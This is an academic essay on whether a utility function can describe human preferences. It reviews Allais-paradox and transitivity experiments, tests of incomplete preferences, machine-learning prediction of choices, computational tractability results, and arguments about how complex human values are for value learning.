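| First choice | 2,400 for certain | 33% chance of 2,500, 66% chance of 2,400, 1% chance of nothing |
| Second choice | 34% chance of 2,400 | 33% chance of 2,500 |

In the first choice, 82 per cent took the certain 2,400. In the second, 83 per cent took the riskier gamble.

No utility function allows both. Let the utility of winning nothing be 0. Someone who prefers the certain 2,400 has

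u(2,400) > 0.33 u(2,500) + 0.66 u(2,400),

and subtracting 0.66 u(2,400) from both sides gives 0.34 u(2,400) > 0.33 u(2,500). But preferring the riskier gamble in the second choice means that 0.33 u(2,500) > 0.34 u(2,400). The contradiction arises whatever the two utilities are, so it doesn't matter how much anyone cares about the extra 100 pounds. The only difference between the two choices is that both options in the first include an additional 66% chance of 2,400, which independence requires people to ignore. Buchak's cautious raffle player makes the same switch, because only the first choice offers her a guarantee.

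Mistakes alone are a poor explanation of Kahneman and Tversky's result. Suppose everyone has expected-utility preferences but sometimes picks the wrong option, at most half the time. In the first choice, 82 per cent took the safer option. At least 64 per cent must then have preferred it, since the other 36 per cent could add at most 18 percentage points by mistake. Those 64 per cent would also prefer the safer option in the second choice and take it at least half the time. So at least 32 per cent should have taken it, but only 17 per cent did.

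Errors in choosing can explain weaker results. In a related problem, also from Allais, the experimenter divides every chance of winning by the same number, say four. Under expected utility theory, this also divides the difference in expected utility between the two options by four, so people with a slight preference will find it harder to tell which option they prefer. If 80 per cent take the safer option before the division and 60 per cent after it, people seem to have become more willing to take risks, though all of them may prefer the safer option both times. McGranaghan and colleagues (2024) asked 900 people to put values on such gambles instead of choosing between them, and found no systematic departure from expected utility. Asking for values can also introduce errors, so this result isn't conclusive.

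Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, reanalysed 81 experiments from 29 studies and concluded that the paradox is fragile. It tends to appear when the prizes are large and imaginary, when the middle prize is close to the top one, and when people see each gamble as a plain list of probabilities. It often reverses when the riskier option gives equal chances of winning the top prize and winning nothing.

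Some experiments in the review show how much the design matters. John Conlisk (1989) gave one group Allais's gambles in the usual wording and another group the same gambles broken into three steps. Steffen Huck and Wieland Müller (2012) compared large imaginary prizes with small real ones, using students and a representative sample of the Dutch public. Aurélien Baillon and colleagues (2016) used gambles that split the risk almost evenly. The figures come from a manuscript version of the review, and the prizes are in 2010 dollars.

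| Experiment | People | Top prize | Obeyed independence | Allais's pattern | Reverse pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conlisk, usual wording | 236 | $8.8 million, imaginary | 50% | 44% | 7% |
| Conlisk, three steps | 212 | $8.8 million, imaginary | 72% | 11% | 17% |
| Huck and Müller, public | 401 | $5.7 million, imaginary | 51% | 34% | 16% |
| Huck and Müller, public | 524 | $28, real | 74% | 19% | 7% |
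| Huck and Müller, students | 74 | $28, real | 92% | 7% | 1% |
| Baillon and colleagues, one of four versions | 155 | $23, real | 41% | 3% | 56% |

Someone who answers at random obeys independence half the time, because two of the four possible pairs of answers are consistent with it. The 50 per cent in Conlisk's first group therefore doesn't support the theory. The 92 per cent among Huck and Müller's students is much higher, and Blavatskyy and colleagues call a theory that explains nine people in ten "remarkably successful". But the riskier gamble in that experiment paid nearly 40 per cent more on average than the certain sum, about $7.80 against $5.60. A student who took the larger average both times would obey independence, and so would many people whose preferences violate it in other choices.

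The reversals also violate independence. In the version of Baillon's experiment in the table, most people violated it in the direction opposite to the one Allais expected, as did between 39 and 44 per cent in the other three versions. The review is therefore stronger evidence against theories built to explain Allais's particular pattern than it is for expected utility. The review adds that if high stakes encourage the paradox, people are more likely to exhibit it in their rare decisions about large sums. Experimenters can seldom test this because they can't afford to pay participants millions.

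### Choices that seem to go in a circle

In 1969, Tversky looked for people with circular preferences. He used five gambles in which the prize fell as the chance of winning rose. In present-day money, the first gave a 7 in 24 chance of $28.00, the second an 8 in 24 chance of $26.60, and so on up to an 11 in 24 chance of $22.40. He showed the chances as sectors of a wheel, on which neighbouring gambles look almost alike. Someone who ignores small differences in the chances will choose the bigger prize from each neighbouring pair, and so prefer the first gamble to the second, the second to the third, and so on. But when she compares the first gamble with the fifth, she may prefer the fifth because it is much more likely to pay.

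From 18 volunteers, Tversky selected eight who seemed prone to cyclic preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Each chose between every pair of gambles 20 times, with other gambles in between. Because people don't always answer the same question the same way, he counted a participant as preferring whichever gamble they chose more than half the time. By that measure, several participants had cyclic preferences.

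Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), object to the measure. They imagine a student who lets his adviser choose between pairs of meeting places. She picks the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two thirds of the time. This is because she teaches in a different building on each of three days and chooses whichever place is closer. Her ranking on any given day is transitive, and the cycle appears only when the student pools the days.

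They therefore ask whether someone's choices could come from a mixture of transitive rankings, with a different one in force at different times. This is possible only if, for any three options x, y and z,

P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) ≤ 1,

where P is the proportion of times she chooses the first option named. If she ranks x above y 90 per cent of the time and y above z 90 per cent of the time, both rankings must hold together at least 80 per cent of the time, and on those occasions she must rank x above z. Someone who chose x over z only 70 per cent of the time would break the rule. The adviser's figures satisfy it exactly, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1.

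When Regenwetter and colleagues reanalysed Tversky's data, six of his eight participants had figures outside the permitted range, but only one was far enough outside to make chance an unlikely explanation. They then repeated the experiment with 18 students whom they had not preselected, adding a second set of cash gambles and a set with prizes such as film rentals and sandwiches. Each student made 818 choices. Of the 54 sets of results, two broke the rule by a statistically significant margin, fewer than expected by chance alone, and both came from the same student.

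Ranyard and Taylor, in *intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, review six replications of Tversky's task and report that the early ones agreed with him, but later research has cast doubt on the evidence. *Risky decision making* also reports that recent studies failed to reproduce his pattern. A Bayesian reanalysis in 2005 favoured Tversky, but Regenwetter and colleagues reply that it did not consider mixtures of transitive rankings.

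But their rule is easy to satisfy. A person who tosses a coin for every choice passes, because 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 is only 0.5. So does someone who always has the same circular preferences but picks the wrong option a third of the time, since her figures would be identical to the adviser's. Regenwetter and colleagues report that their test rejected about 77 per cent of 1,000 simulated alternatives, but they drew all of these from outside the range the rule permits, so none represented circular preferences with that many errors. The experiments show that the evidence for circular preferences is weak, but not that people have no such preferences.

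The defence of transitivity also creates a problem for the utility view. If a student's ranking of five simple gambles changes from one minute to the next, a utility function can represent each ranking, but no single function can represent them all. An economist would need many functions, with a probability for each, to describe her. In the adviser's case, the variation has an obvious cause, her location, and a single function that includes location can account for it. Nobody has identified such a cause for most of the variation in the laboratory.

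### Telling indifference from a missing preference

Tversky's participants and the students in the 2011 experiment had to choose one gamble from every pair. Regenwetter and colleagues criticise this method because it makes every set of answers look complete.

Someone who presses a "no preference" button may be indifferent between the options or unable to rank them. In *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (2019), Elena Cettolin and Arno Riedl used small improvements to tell the two apart. Participants could choose a bet with known chances, choose a bet with unknown chances, or let a random device decide. The experimenters improved the known bet in steps. Someone who is indifferent at one step should prefer the known bet at the next, so she has a reason to let the device decide only once. Many participants let it decide at several steps in a row, as one would expect if they couldn't rank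 the bets. Cettolin and Riedl also consider that participants may have liked randomising, perhaps as protection against the unknown chances.

Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva (2017) found evidence that people randomise on purpose. In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, they told students that they would ask them the same question several times in a row. A large majority still changed their answers on some questions. Their rankings are very unlikely to have changed within seconds, so the students were probably either hedging or picking arbitrarily between options they didn't rank.

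It is also unclear how to pay someone who says she can't rank two gambles. Economists like to pay people according to their answers, so that they have a reason to answer truthfully. In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences* (2022), Kirby Nielsen and Luca Rigotti used participants' rankings to estimate their preferences, then paid them according to the estimate. Claiming a preference they didn't have would make the estimate worse. About 40 per cent of participants said at least once that they couldn't rank two gambles, though they did so infrequently. Such gaps were about as common when the chances of winning were known as when they weren't, which suggests that people were unsure how much they liked the gambles rather than how likely they were to win. Participants' answers became less consistent when they were forced to choose.

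This supports the stronger complexity view of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues. It also suggests that some of the inconsistency in forced-choice experiments comes from gaps that forcing a choice hides. But the gaps were rare, and a utility function might still be a good approximation for most pairs of gambles. Sums of money are unusually easy to compare. There would probably be more gaps between options like the nurse's jobs, but the experiments didn't test any.

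### How inconsistent are people's purchases?

Afriat's theorem gives a pass-or-fail test, and a single careless purchase can make someone fail. To measure how inconsistent a person's choices are, economists use an index, also due to Afriat, of how much her budgets would have to shrink before the contradictions disappeared.

The shopper who bought one loaf and two boxes of fruit one week and two loaves and one box the next spent $5 each time, when she could have had the other week's basket for $4. The contradiction disappears if we count a basket as a cheaper alternative only when it cost less than 80 per cent of what she spent, so her score is 0.8. A perfectly consistent shopper scores 1.

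In *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2014), Syngjoo Choi, Shachar Kariv and colleagues gave 25 problems to 1,182 Dutch adults. In each problem, participants divided a budget between two accounts, knowing that a fair draw would decide which one paid out. The relative cost of putting a pound in each account varied between problems. The average consistency score was about 0.88, and people with more education and higher incomes were more consistent. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with 15 to 19 per cent more household wealth. Consistent people may manage their money better, or something else may cause both consistency and wealth.

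An average of 0.88 means a typical participant's choices were far from perfectly consistent but not erratic. A high score doesn't guarantee good decisions. Someone who puts everything into the first account every time scores 1, because a function that values only that account fits all her choices. But when the second account is cheaper, the same budget would buy her a larger prize with the same chance of winning. Choi and colleagues therefore also used a stricter test that counts such choices as failures.

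Generous choices can also be consistent. In *Giving According to GARP*, James Andreoni and John Miller (2002) let students divide money between themselves and another person, and varied how much it cost to give. Nearly all the students made choices that fitted some utility function exactly or very nearly. This answers the objection that generosity is too irregular to model, but Sen could accept the result, since the function fits equally well whether the students gave from sympathy or from commitment.

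### Whether the violations are mistakes

Leonard Savage, who extended expected utility theory to cases without known probabilities, made the choices Allais predicted. He later set the gambles out as a lottery with numbered tickets, saw that the two choices differed only in tickets that paid the same whichever gamble he picked, and decided that he had made an error. Allais thought such choices could be reasonable. Mongin (2019) reconstructs Allais's normative argument for this view and contrasts it with economists' use of the paradox, from the late 1970s onwards, as an empirical refutation of expected utility. If most people who make these choices are making an error, as Savage decided he had, the violations don't refute the claim that a rational person's preferences satisfy independence, but if Allais was right, they may be evidence against it.

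Paul Slovic and Tversky (1974) showed people Savage's argument for obeying the independence axiom and Allais's argument for breaking it, then let them choose again. Most of those who had violated the axiom violated it again. However, the group was small and the millions at stake were hypothetical. Reading an argument is also different from discovering a contradiction in one's own answers.

Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck (2022) took the second approach in *When Choices Are Mistakes*. Participants first selected the rules they wanted their decisions to follow, from a set that included transitivity and independence, and had an incentive to select only rules they endorsed. They then chose between lotteries. When someone's choices broke a rule she had selected, the experimenters pointed out the conflict and let her change the choices, drop the rule or leave both as they were. Many participants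 wanted to follow the rules, and many revised their choices to fit them.

This is better evidence for Savage's side than the consistency of anyone's first answers, because the participants themselves treated the violations as errors. But a rule can look attractive in the abstract to someone who hasn't thought about the cases where it is hard to accept, as independence does to people who haven't met Allais's gambles. The participants also didn't all agree, since some kept both the rule and their conflicting choices, and others dropped the rule. Conlisk's three-step wording leaves the same doubt. It may have helped people see that part of the gamble was irrelevant, or it may have hidden the guarantee that they reasonably cared about.

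*Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity* (Oprea, 2024) reports an experiment in which 184 people online put dollar values on sets of 100 boxes, with and without risk. One set had $25 in 90 of the boxes and nothing in the other ten. In the lottery version, the experimenter opened one box at random and paid what was in it. In the riskless version, which Oprea calls a mirror, the experimenter paid the average of all 100 boxes, so the set was worth exactly $22.50 whatever a person's attitude to risk.

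In such experiments, people usually value a 10% chance of $25 at more than its average payout and a 90% chance at less. With losses, the pattern reverses. Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, the best-known rival to expected utility, explains this by supposing that people give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little, a weighting that violates independence. It also says that losses matter more to people than gains of the same size. Oprea found both patterns in the lotteries, as expected, but also in the mirrors, which carried no risk. The pattern across probabilities was about 97% as strong in the mirrors as in the lotteries, and the extra weight on losses was about 80% as strong. People who made large errors with mirrors tended to make large errors with lotteries (correlation 0.68).

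Oprea concludes that much of this behaviour is a response to complexity, meaning the effort of working out what a set of boxes is worth. He also concludes that economists should ignore such behaviour when they judge what is good for people. Changing how participants stated their values had about four times as much effect as removing the risk. When he repeated the experiment with university students and five times the stakes, the patterns without risk were weaker relative to those with risk, at 82 and 54 per cent of their strength.

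Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment*, attribute the result to a confusing experiment. Three quarters of the participants had made errors on the comprehension questions. They also chose plainly worse options far more often than people in earlier studies. The revised comment argues that such noisy answers alone produce the familiar pattern. Someone who names a random amount between $0 and $25 will average $12.50, which is too high for a 10% chance of $25 and too low for a 90% chance, whether or not there is any risk. According to the comment, participants who probably understood the task valued mirrors correctly and lotteries as prospect theory predicts.

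Oprea replied that this conclusion depends on how the critics chose to analyse the data. They looked at the median participant, which he argues hides errors that still lean heavily towards the familiar pattern, even among people who answered the questions correctly. He also writes that his paper is about why people behave as prospect theory describes, and doesn't reject the theory as a description of behaviour. The blog Data Colada objects that the paper doesn't explain how complexity would lead to these errors in particular.

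The critics seem right that the headline figures overstate how alike the two tasks are, since most of the data come from people who had misunderstood something. Oprea's reply shows that some of the bias remains when those people are excluded. But either outcome is a problem for someone who wants to infer people's values from their choices. If the critics are right, attentive people's attitudes to risk really do depart from expected utility. If Oprea is right, underlying preferences might satisfy the axioms, but an economist would have to correct the choices before fitting a utility function to them, and couldn't tell from the choices alone which ones need correcting.

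Feeling unsure of a decision may be a sign that it was a mistake. Bernheim and colleagues (2026) used choices between pairs of lotteries to test whether participants' reported uncertainty reliably identifies decisions that could be improved. *Note on When are Decisions Improvable*, a response to their study, examines how people interpret the question about certainty. A participant could take it to ask how sure she is that the lottery will pay her, rather than how sure she is that she chose the best option, and only the second is relevant to whether she made a mistake.

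### From small sums to a person's values

Experimenters can usually afford to pay only small sums, and caution over small sums is a poor guide to someone's utility function for wealth. Suppose the nurse would refuse an even chance of losing £100 or winning £110, however rich or poor she was, and that an extra pound never matters more to her as she gets richer. If she maximises the expected utility of her wealth, winning £110 would add no more utility than losing £100 would take away. So a pound is worth at most ten elevenths as much to her when she is £110 richer as when she is £100 poorer. Since she would refuse the bet at any level of wealth, every extra £210 cuts the value of a pound to her by at least an eleventh.

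Those cuts add up quickly. However much she won, the gain could be worth no more than

210 × (1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + …) = 2,310

times what a pound is worth to her now. In the other direction, each pound matters at least a tenth more for every £210 she loses, so losing £1,680 would cost her about 2,400 times the present value of a pound. She would have to refuse an even chance of losing £1,680 or winning a billion. Matthew Rabin proved a tighter version in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* (2000), in which a loss of $1,000 is enough. Since hardly anyone would refuse such a bet, ordinary caution over £100 must have some other explanation, such as a dislike of losses or a habit of judging each bet on its own.

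A defender can say that the nurse's utility function applies to gains and losses instead of total wealth. That avoids the absurd prediction, but the function then describes how she responds to changes from her current position, and no longer how much she values one financial position over another.

Laboratory choices are still strong evidence on some points. A deliberate violation of an axiom counts just as much when the prize is only $25, and small sums are enough to show that wording changes what people choose. Obeying the axioms in an experiment, however, shows less than violating them does. A student who divides tokens between two accounts with perfect consistency may have no settled view about whether to move away from an ailing parent.

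Even when an experimenter finds a stable rate at which a participant trades her own money for someone else's, that rate applies only to the outcomes she was offered. It doesn't show what she would give up for a friend, or whether being asked would insult her. Raz could accept that her choices passed every test of consistency and still object that none of the options involved her friendships.

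## Prediction and computation: how complex a human utility function would have to be

A utility function might still fit most of a person's choices even if some of them break an axiom in the laboratory. How accurate it could be, and how complicated it would have to be, depends on how many things people care about and how those things interact. Experiments with a few pairs of gambles provide little evidence about either.

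### Too many values to list

In *Fake Utility Functions*, Yudkowsky replies to people who think they have found one simple goal to give a superintelligent machine. A utility function can have any number of terms, and he thinks a human one would need many, because evolution gave people "a thousand shards of desire" instead of one master goal. For example, a mother doesn't derive her love for her daughter from some other value.

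Suppose someone proposes that a machine should maximise complexity, because families are complex and so family love would be protected. The machine would look for the most complex thing it could make, and would have no reason to prefer families. Yudkowsky suspects that the proposer values the love itself and chose complexity as a way to get it. He compares reducing human morality to a simple function to compressing a large computer file to ten bits. Ten bits can distinguish only 1,024 files, so almost nothing of the original would survive.

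In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) imagine an all-powerful genie that will enforce any moral theory you give it, literally and forever. If you tell it to maximise pleasure, it might fill the universe with tiny minds that each repeat one pleasant experience. If you tell it to satisfy people's desires, it might rewire everyone to want nothing except to lie on the ground. Most people would hate both results, so they must value something besides pleasure and satisfied desires. Other short utility functions would probably leave something out too. Any omission is disastrous when the genie has unlimited power, but an economist can ignore most of what people value and still predict their grocery purchases well.

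Muehlhauser and Helm also cite psychological evidence. In one study, researchers showed men two photographs of women's faces, asked which was more attractive, and sometimes secretly handed them the other photograph. Few noticed, and the rest readily explained why they preferred the face they had just rejected. People apparently can't write down their own utility functions by introspection. That makes their values hard to specify but doesn't show that the values are complex, since people could be equally wrong about a simple preference.

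Evidence from neuroscience is more mixed. Researchers have found neurons in primates whose firing rates track the expected value of the available actions, which suggests that something like utility exists in the brain. But Muehlhauser and Helm report that these values shift with what a person is looking at and what she thinks she owns, and that habit and deliberation produce separate valuations. A utility function for such a person would need to include her attention and habits as well as her options.

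### A model of hesitation

Sotala's *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful* suggests that another kind of model would describe people better, whether or not a utility function could fit them. It quotes the philosopher Tim van Gelder, who complains that utility theory and nearly all its variants treat utilities as fixed, don't explain where they come from, and can't account for hesitation or for the relation between how long people deliberate and what they choose.

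As an alternative, Sotala describes decision field theory, which Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend published in 1993. It holds that a person's attention moves back and forth between the possible consequences of her options. Each consequence she thinks about adds to or subtracts from a running total for each option, and she chooses when one total reaches a threshold. For the nurse, thinking about visits to her parent would favour the nearby job, and thinking about rent would favour the better-paid one. If her threshold is low, whatever comes to mind first may decide her choice. If it is high, as it would be for an important decision, she takes longer and is more likely to choose the option that does better on average. The theory also predicts that people in a hurry will more often stay with what they already have, because a low threshold gives them little time to move away from their starting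 point.

A function that gives the nearby job 1 and the other 0.6 predicts none of this. However, decision field theory also starts from utilities, and replaces the simple rule for choosing between options. The theory would reduce to expected utility theory if attention never fluctuated, and Sotala points out that the 1993 version still assumes that each payoff has a fixed value. Sotala had come across the theory only two days earlier and didn't vouch for it.

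One commenter replied that simple models in microeconomics already predict behaviour well. For example, they predict that people buy less of something when its price rises, and that rent caps cause a shortage of flats. Sotala agreed that a utility function can be a useful simplification in some situations. Another commenter called the prediction about prices trivial. This objection has some merit, because even shoppers who spent their money at random would buy less bread on average if its price doubled, since their budgets would cover fewer loaves. A fairer test is to compare utility functions with other models on the same large set of choices.

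### Predicting thousands of gambles

Psychologists ran that test on choices between gambles. Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*, presented an online dataset of more than 240,000 judgements on over 13,000 problems, where earlier datasets had fewer than 300 problems. Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, then used 9,831 problems to compare families of theories. They used a neural network to find the shape of the utility function for money that best fitted the data, instead of guessing it. They did the same for prospect theory's probability weights, then removed one restriction after another until the network could use any information about either gamble. They tested each model on about 1,000 problems not used to train it.

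| Model | What a gamble's value depends on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | the utility of each payoff and its stated probability | 81.41% |
| Prospect theory | the same, with distorted probabilities | 82.33% |
| Mixture of theories | two utility curves and two probability curves, blended differently for each pair of gambles | 84.15% |
| Unrestricted network | anything about either gamble | 84.81% |

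Accuracy here is the share of problems in which the model picked the gamble that most people chose. The unrestricted network is 3.4 percentage points more accurate than expected utility, which removes about 18 per cent of expected utility's wrong predictions. That is a real improvement, but Peterson and colleagues regard the network as a guide to how well any theory could do on these problems. By this measure, expected utility achieves most of the possible accuracy with one curve for the value of money. Sotala's critic could fairly count that as a success.

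The remaining gap matters because it comes from context. In the best models, how attractive a gamble is depends on the gamble next to it, so no single number can represent its value in every comparison. A utility function for 100 gambles needs only 100 numbers to rank all 4,950 pairs. If context can change a gamble's value in any way, the ranking of each pair may have to be learned separately. The mixture model avoids this by using the same few utility curves for every pair and changing only how it blends them. The highest payoff, the lowest payoff and the spread of payoffs across both gambles best predicted which curve applied.

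These predictions are mostly about groups, however. Even if every person had a fixed utility function, differences between people's functions could make the majority's choices look as though they depended on context. The majority could even prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Peterson and colleagues partly address this problem. They found similar results for individuals in a second dataset of 1,000 problems, and when they adjusted the mixture model to individual participants, it predicted their choices somewhat better than prospect theory did (a mean squared error of 0.058 against 0.063).

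Carelessness may also explain part of the gap. The simpler theories made some of their largest errors on problems in which every outcome of one gamble was better than every outcome of the other. *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* (Thomas, Straub and colleagues, 2024) found that the online participants chose the better gamble in such problems less reliably than laboratory data would suggest. A network trained on laboratory choices had a squared error of 0.0053 on new laboratory problems but 0.0277 on the online ones. When Thomas and colleagues assumed that some online participants were guessing and that the others made noisy choices, the error on the online problems fell to 0.0153. So more than half of the difference between the datasets may be noise. This doesn't show that the context effects are noise too. But a model that can treat easy and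 hard pairs differently will fit careless participants better than one that can't, even if nobody's values depend on context.

Flexible models have an advantage in strategic games as well as gambles. In *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025) analysed over 90,000 decisions in more than 2,400 two-player games, and a neural network predicted choices better than the leading theories.

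### Good predictions without a utility function

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, built a much larger model, Centaur, that covers many kinds of experiment. They trained Llama, a language model from Meta, on transcripts of 160 psychological experiments, which contain 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 participants in tasks that include gambling, memory and learning by trial and error.

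The researchers kept a tenth of the participants out of the training data and tested how well Centaur predicted their responses. On a score where lower is better, Centaur averaged 0.44, and models that psychologists had designed for the particular tasks averaged 0.56. These scores mean that Centaur assigned a probability of roughly 64 per cent to the response a person actually made, while the specialised models assigned roughly 57 per cent. Centaur did better in all but one of the experiments. It also predicted choices in experiments outside its training data, such as a version of a familiar task with magic carpets instead of spaceships. Prospect theory was among the specialised models, but many of the others concern learning or memory, so these averages don't measure how much better Centaur predicts choices than expected utility theory does.

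Binz and colleagues present Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of cognition. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that a model can predict behaviour without proposing a mechanism for it, and that such a model isn't a theory of cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) likewise questions whether a match in behaviour is a sign that the model works the way people do. These objections seem right about explanation, and they are consistent with Centaur predicting well.

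Centaur's success is weaker evidence for either side of the debate about utility than it looks. A perfect predictor would reproduce any circular preferences people had, which no utility function can do. It would also have to reproduce people's mistakes. Suppose the nurse misreads a contract and takes a job she would have refused if she had understood it. A model that predicted this would be accurate, but anyone who inferred her values from its prediction would get them wrong. On the other hand, nobody can find a utility function inside a model with 70 billion parameters, but that doesn't show that the people it predicts have none. Such a model could learn to predict a person with perfectly consistent preferences as easily as anyone else.

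### A million combinations

Even if a person's preferences are perfectly consistent, a utility function for them could be enormous. Suppose a job can have or lack each of twenty features, such as night shifts, a pension or a short journey to the nurse's parent. That gives 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. If the value of each feature can depend on all the others, the function may need a separate number for every combination. At one judgement a second, without stopping, the nurse would take about twelve days to supply them, or almost 35,000 years if there were forty features.

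If the features simply add up, she needs only twenty weights:

u = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₂₀x₂₀,

where each x is 1 if the job has that feature and 0 if it doesn't. But this makes a car worth the same to her whether she lives beside the hospital or an hour away. Suppose she also allows each pair of features to be worth more or less together than separately. There are 190 pairs, so she needs 210 numbers, which is tedious but possible. How long the function has to be therefore depends much more on how the things she values interact than on how many of them there are. A thousand shards of desire would need only a thousand weights if each contributed the same amount whatever the others were doing.

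A short utility function can still be hard to use. Suppose a host is expecting one guest but doesn't know which of 100 people it will be. She is cooking thirty dishes and can make each one mild or spicy. Each person cares about only two of the dishes and will be content if at least one of them is made the way they like. Her utility function is just 1 if the guest is content and 0 otherwise. She can compare any two menus by counting how many of the 100 people each would satisfy. But to find the best menu this way, she would have to check over a billion of them, and every extra dish doubles the number.

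### Which preferences a person could act on

In *Computationally Tractable Choice*, Camara (2021) uses problems like the host's to work out which utility functions anyone could maximise in practice. He calls choices tractable if some algorithm can make them in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the menu's description. This generous standard applies to a person with a computer as well as to an unaided brain.

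His first theorem concerns someone who makes many decisions at once, such as an investor who picks from a few options for each of many assets. Suppose her choices maximise expected utility, are tractable, and don't depend on how the assets are labelled. Then, if P ≠ NP, her utility function must be a sum with a separate term for each decision:

u(x) = u₁(x₁) + u₂(x₂) + … + uₙ(xₙ).

P ≠ NP is the conjecture that, roughly, some problems have no fast method for solving them even though a proposed answer can be checked quickly. Nobody has proved it, but 88 per cent of theoretical computer scientists in a 2018 poll believed it.

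The proof shows that if someone could quickly maximise a function that isn't a sum of this kind, other people could use her choices to solve a famously hard problem. The host's dinner problem, for example, is the same as marking each of thirty statements true or false so that as many as possible of 100 conditions of the form "this or that" are met. Computer scientists have shown that no fast method can solve all such problems unless P = NP. Camara extends the argument to every utility function that treats the decisions alike and isn't a sum.

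The theorem rules out some ordinary preferences. If an investor cares only about her total income, her choices can be tractable only if every extra pound matters equally to her. Bernoulli's logarithm of wealth doesn't meet this condition. To follow his formula exactly across many investments, she would have to consider how all their risks combine, and no known method can do that quickly in every case.

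When the decisions aren't interchangeable, Camara's result relies on a stronger conjecture but allows more preferences. In his example, someone chooses where to live, how much sunscreen to buy and whether to buy a winter coat. Her needs for sunscreen and a coat both depend on where she lives, so she can plan her shopping separately for each place, then choose the place. Camara proves that utility functions are tractable if and only if they limit such interactions in a particular way. If the other nineteen of the nurse's twenty features each depended on where she lived but not on one another, her utility function would need 39 numbers instead of a million.

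The choices people really make are tractable, which Camara elsewhere calls almost a tautology. So if people maximise expected utility in every situation of this kind, their utility functions must be close to sums. Many people do treat related decisions separately. *Revealing Choice Bracketing* (2020) classified 68 to 78 per cent of participants in its experiments as doing so, and only 6 to 13 per cent as considering their decisions together. But a theorem about very long menus can't explain what people do in a short experiment, and the participants may just have wanted to save effort.

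Camara's theorem allows a person to have a more complicated utility function. The host has one, and her rankings of any two menus satisfy all the axioms, but she can't reliably find the best menu among a vast number of them. An observer who assumed she had found it would infer the wrong utility function from what she cooked.

Camara's conclusion about rationality is harder to reconcile with the utility view. The host could toss a coin for each dish. Each possible guest would then have a one-in-four chance of being disappointed, because both of their dishes would have to come out wrong, and the host would satisfy 75 of the 100 on average. But people who choose at random don't obey the expected-utility axioms. Camara proves that for many goals, including the host's, any tractable way of choosing that does obey the axioms will sometimes achieve only a negligible fraction of the best possible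 result. Money-pump arguments are meant to show that people who break the axioms end up worse off, but the host may have to break them to get most of what she wants.

The theorem concerns the hardest menus, and many real ones are easier. It also doesn't show that any single menu is hard, because an algorithm could have the answer to that one stored in advance. A defender can correctly reply that the host's goal is itself a utility function, so the theorem assumes that people have one. But this defends a claim about what people aim at rather than what they choose, and a record of choices is much weaker evidence about aims.

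### Whether a few basic values are enough

de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, thinks people overestimate how complex human values are. He has never met the cousin of Emmanuel Macron, the French president, but he is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom. He can work this out because a scorpion would threaten the cousin's health, which he has good reason to think the cousin values. In the same way, most of what people want is a means to something else they want, so someone who knows their basic values and their beliefs can predict how they would judge things they have never encountered.

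His formula adds an outcome's intrinsic value to the value of the changes it makes to the chances of other outcomes the person cares about. Suppose Miriam assigns a value of −100 to having the flu and 0 to not having it. She thinks a vaccine would cut her risk from 20 to 5 per cent. Her expected value is −20 without the vaccine and −5 with it, so the vaccine is worth 15 to her if she doesn't mind the injection. It would be worth nothing if she learned that she was already immune.

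de Font-Reaulx argues that a bare utility function hides this structure. It could record that Miriam values both the vaccine and being free of flu, but not that she values one because of the other. He is right about a list of numbers, and his point explains why the table with a million entries is misleading. If the twenty features of a job matter to the nurse only because they affect her parent's comfort, her own health and her income, she can work out the million values from three basic ones and her beliefs about how jobs affect them. Expected utility theory already has room for this, since it combines the utilities of final outcomes with probabilities. His proposal therefore supports a version of the utility view in which the function covers only what people value for its own sake.

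Some of the complexity has moved from her values to her beliefs, and she has a great many beliefs. Other people can learn most facts about jobs and illnesses without asking her, but where she is mistaken, they can't learn what she believes from the facts alone. Suppose a smoker gets 5 units of pleasure from smoking and wrongly believes it is harmless, when it adds a 10 per cent risk of an illness he values at −100. Smoking is worth 5 to him according to his beliefs, but −5 according to the facts. The formula distinguishes these two values, but de Font-Reaulx leaves open which one an AI system should act on.

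He also doesn't show that the list of basic values is short. He doubts that pleasure and pain are enough, and if Yudkowsky is right that a mother's love doesn't derive from any other value, it must be listed separately. The scorpion is an easy case because almost everyone values their health. It would be much harder to infer from the nurse's basic values how she should weigh her parent's last years against her own career, because that depends on exactly how much each matters to her.

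Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, gives some harder tests. American law once held that a landowner controlled everything above her land, without limit. After the aeroplane was invented, Congress made the airways public. A utility function that recorded only a preference for unlimited control would count every flight as a loss. De Font-Reaulx's approach handles this case better. If landowners wanted control of the air in order to use their land in peace, an aircraft far overhead takes away little they cared about.

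Inner conflict is more difficult because de Font-Reaulx's method infers a person's values on the assumption that her actions serve them. In a task called Less Is More, a child sees one tray with five treats and one with two, and gets the treats from the tray she doesn't point at. Three-year-olds often point at the tray with five and get two, even though they understand the rule. Their pointing fits a preference for fewer treats, although they want more, and no false belief explains it.

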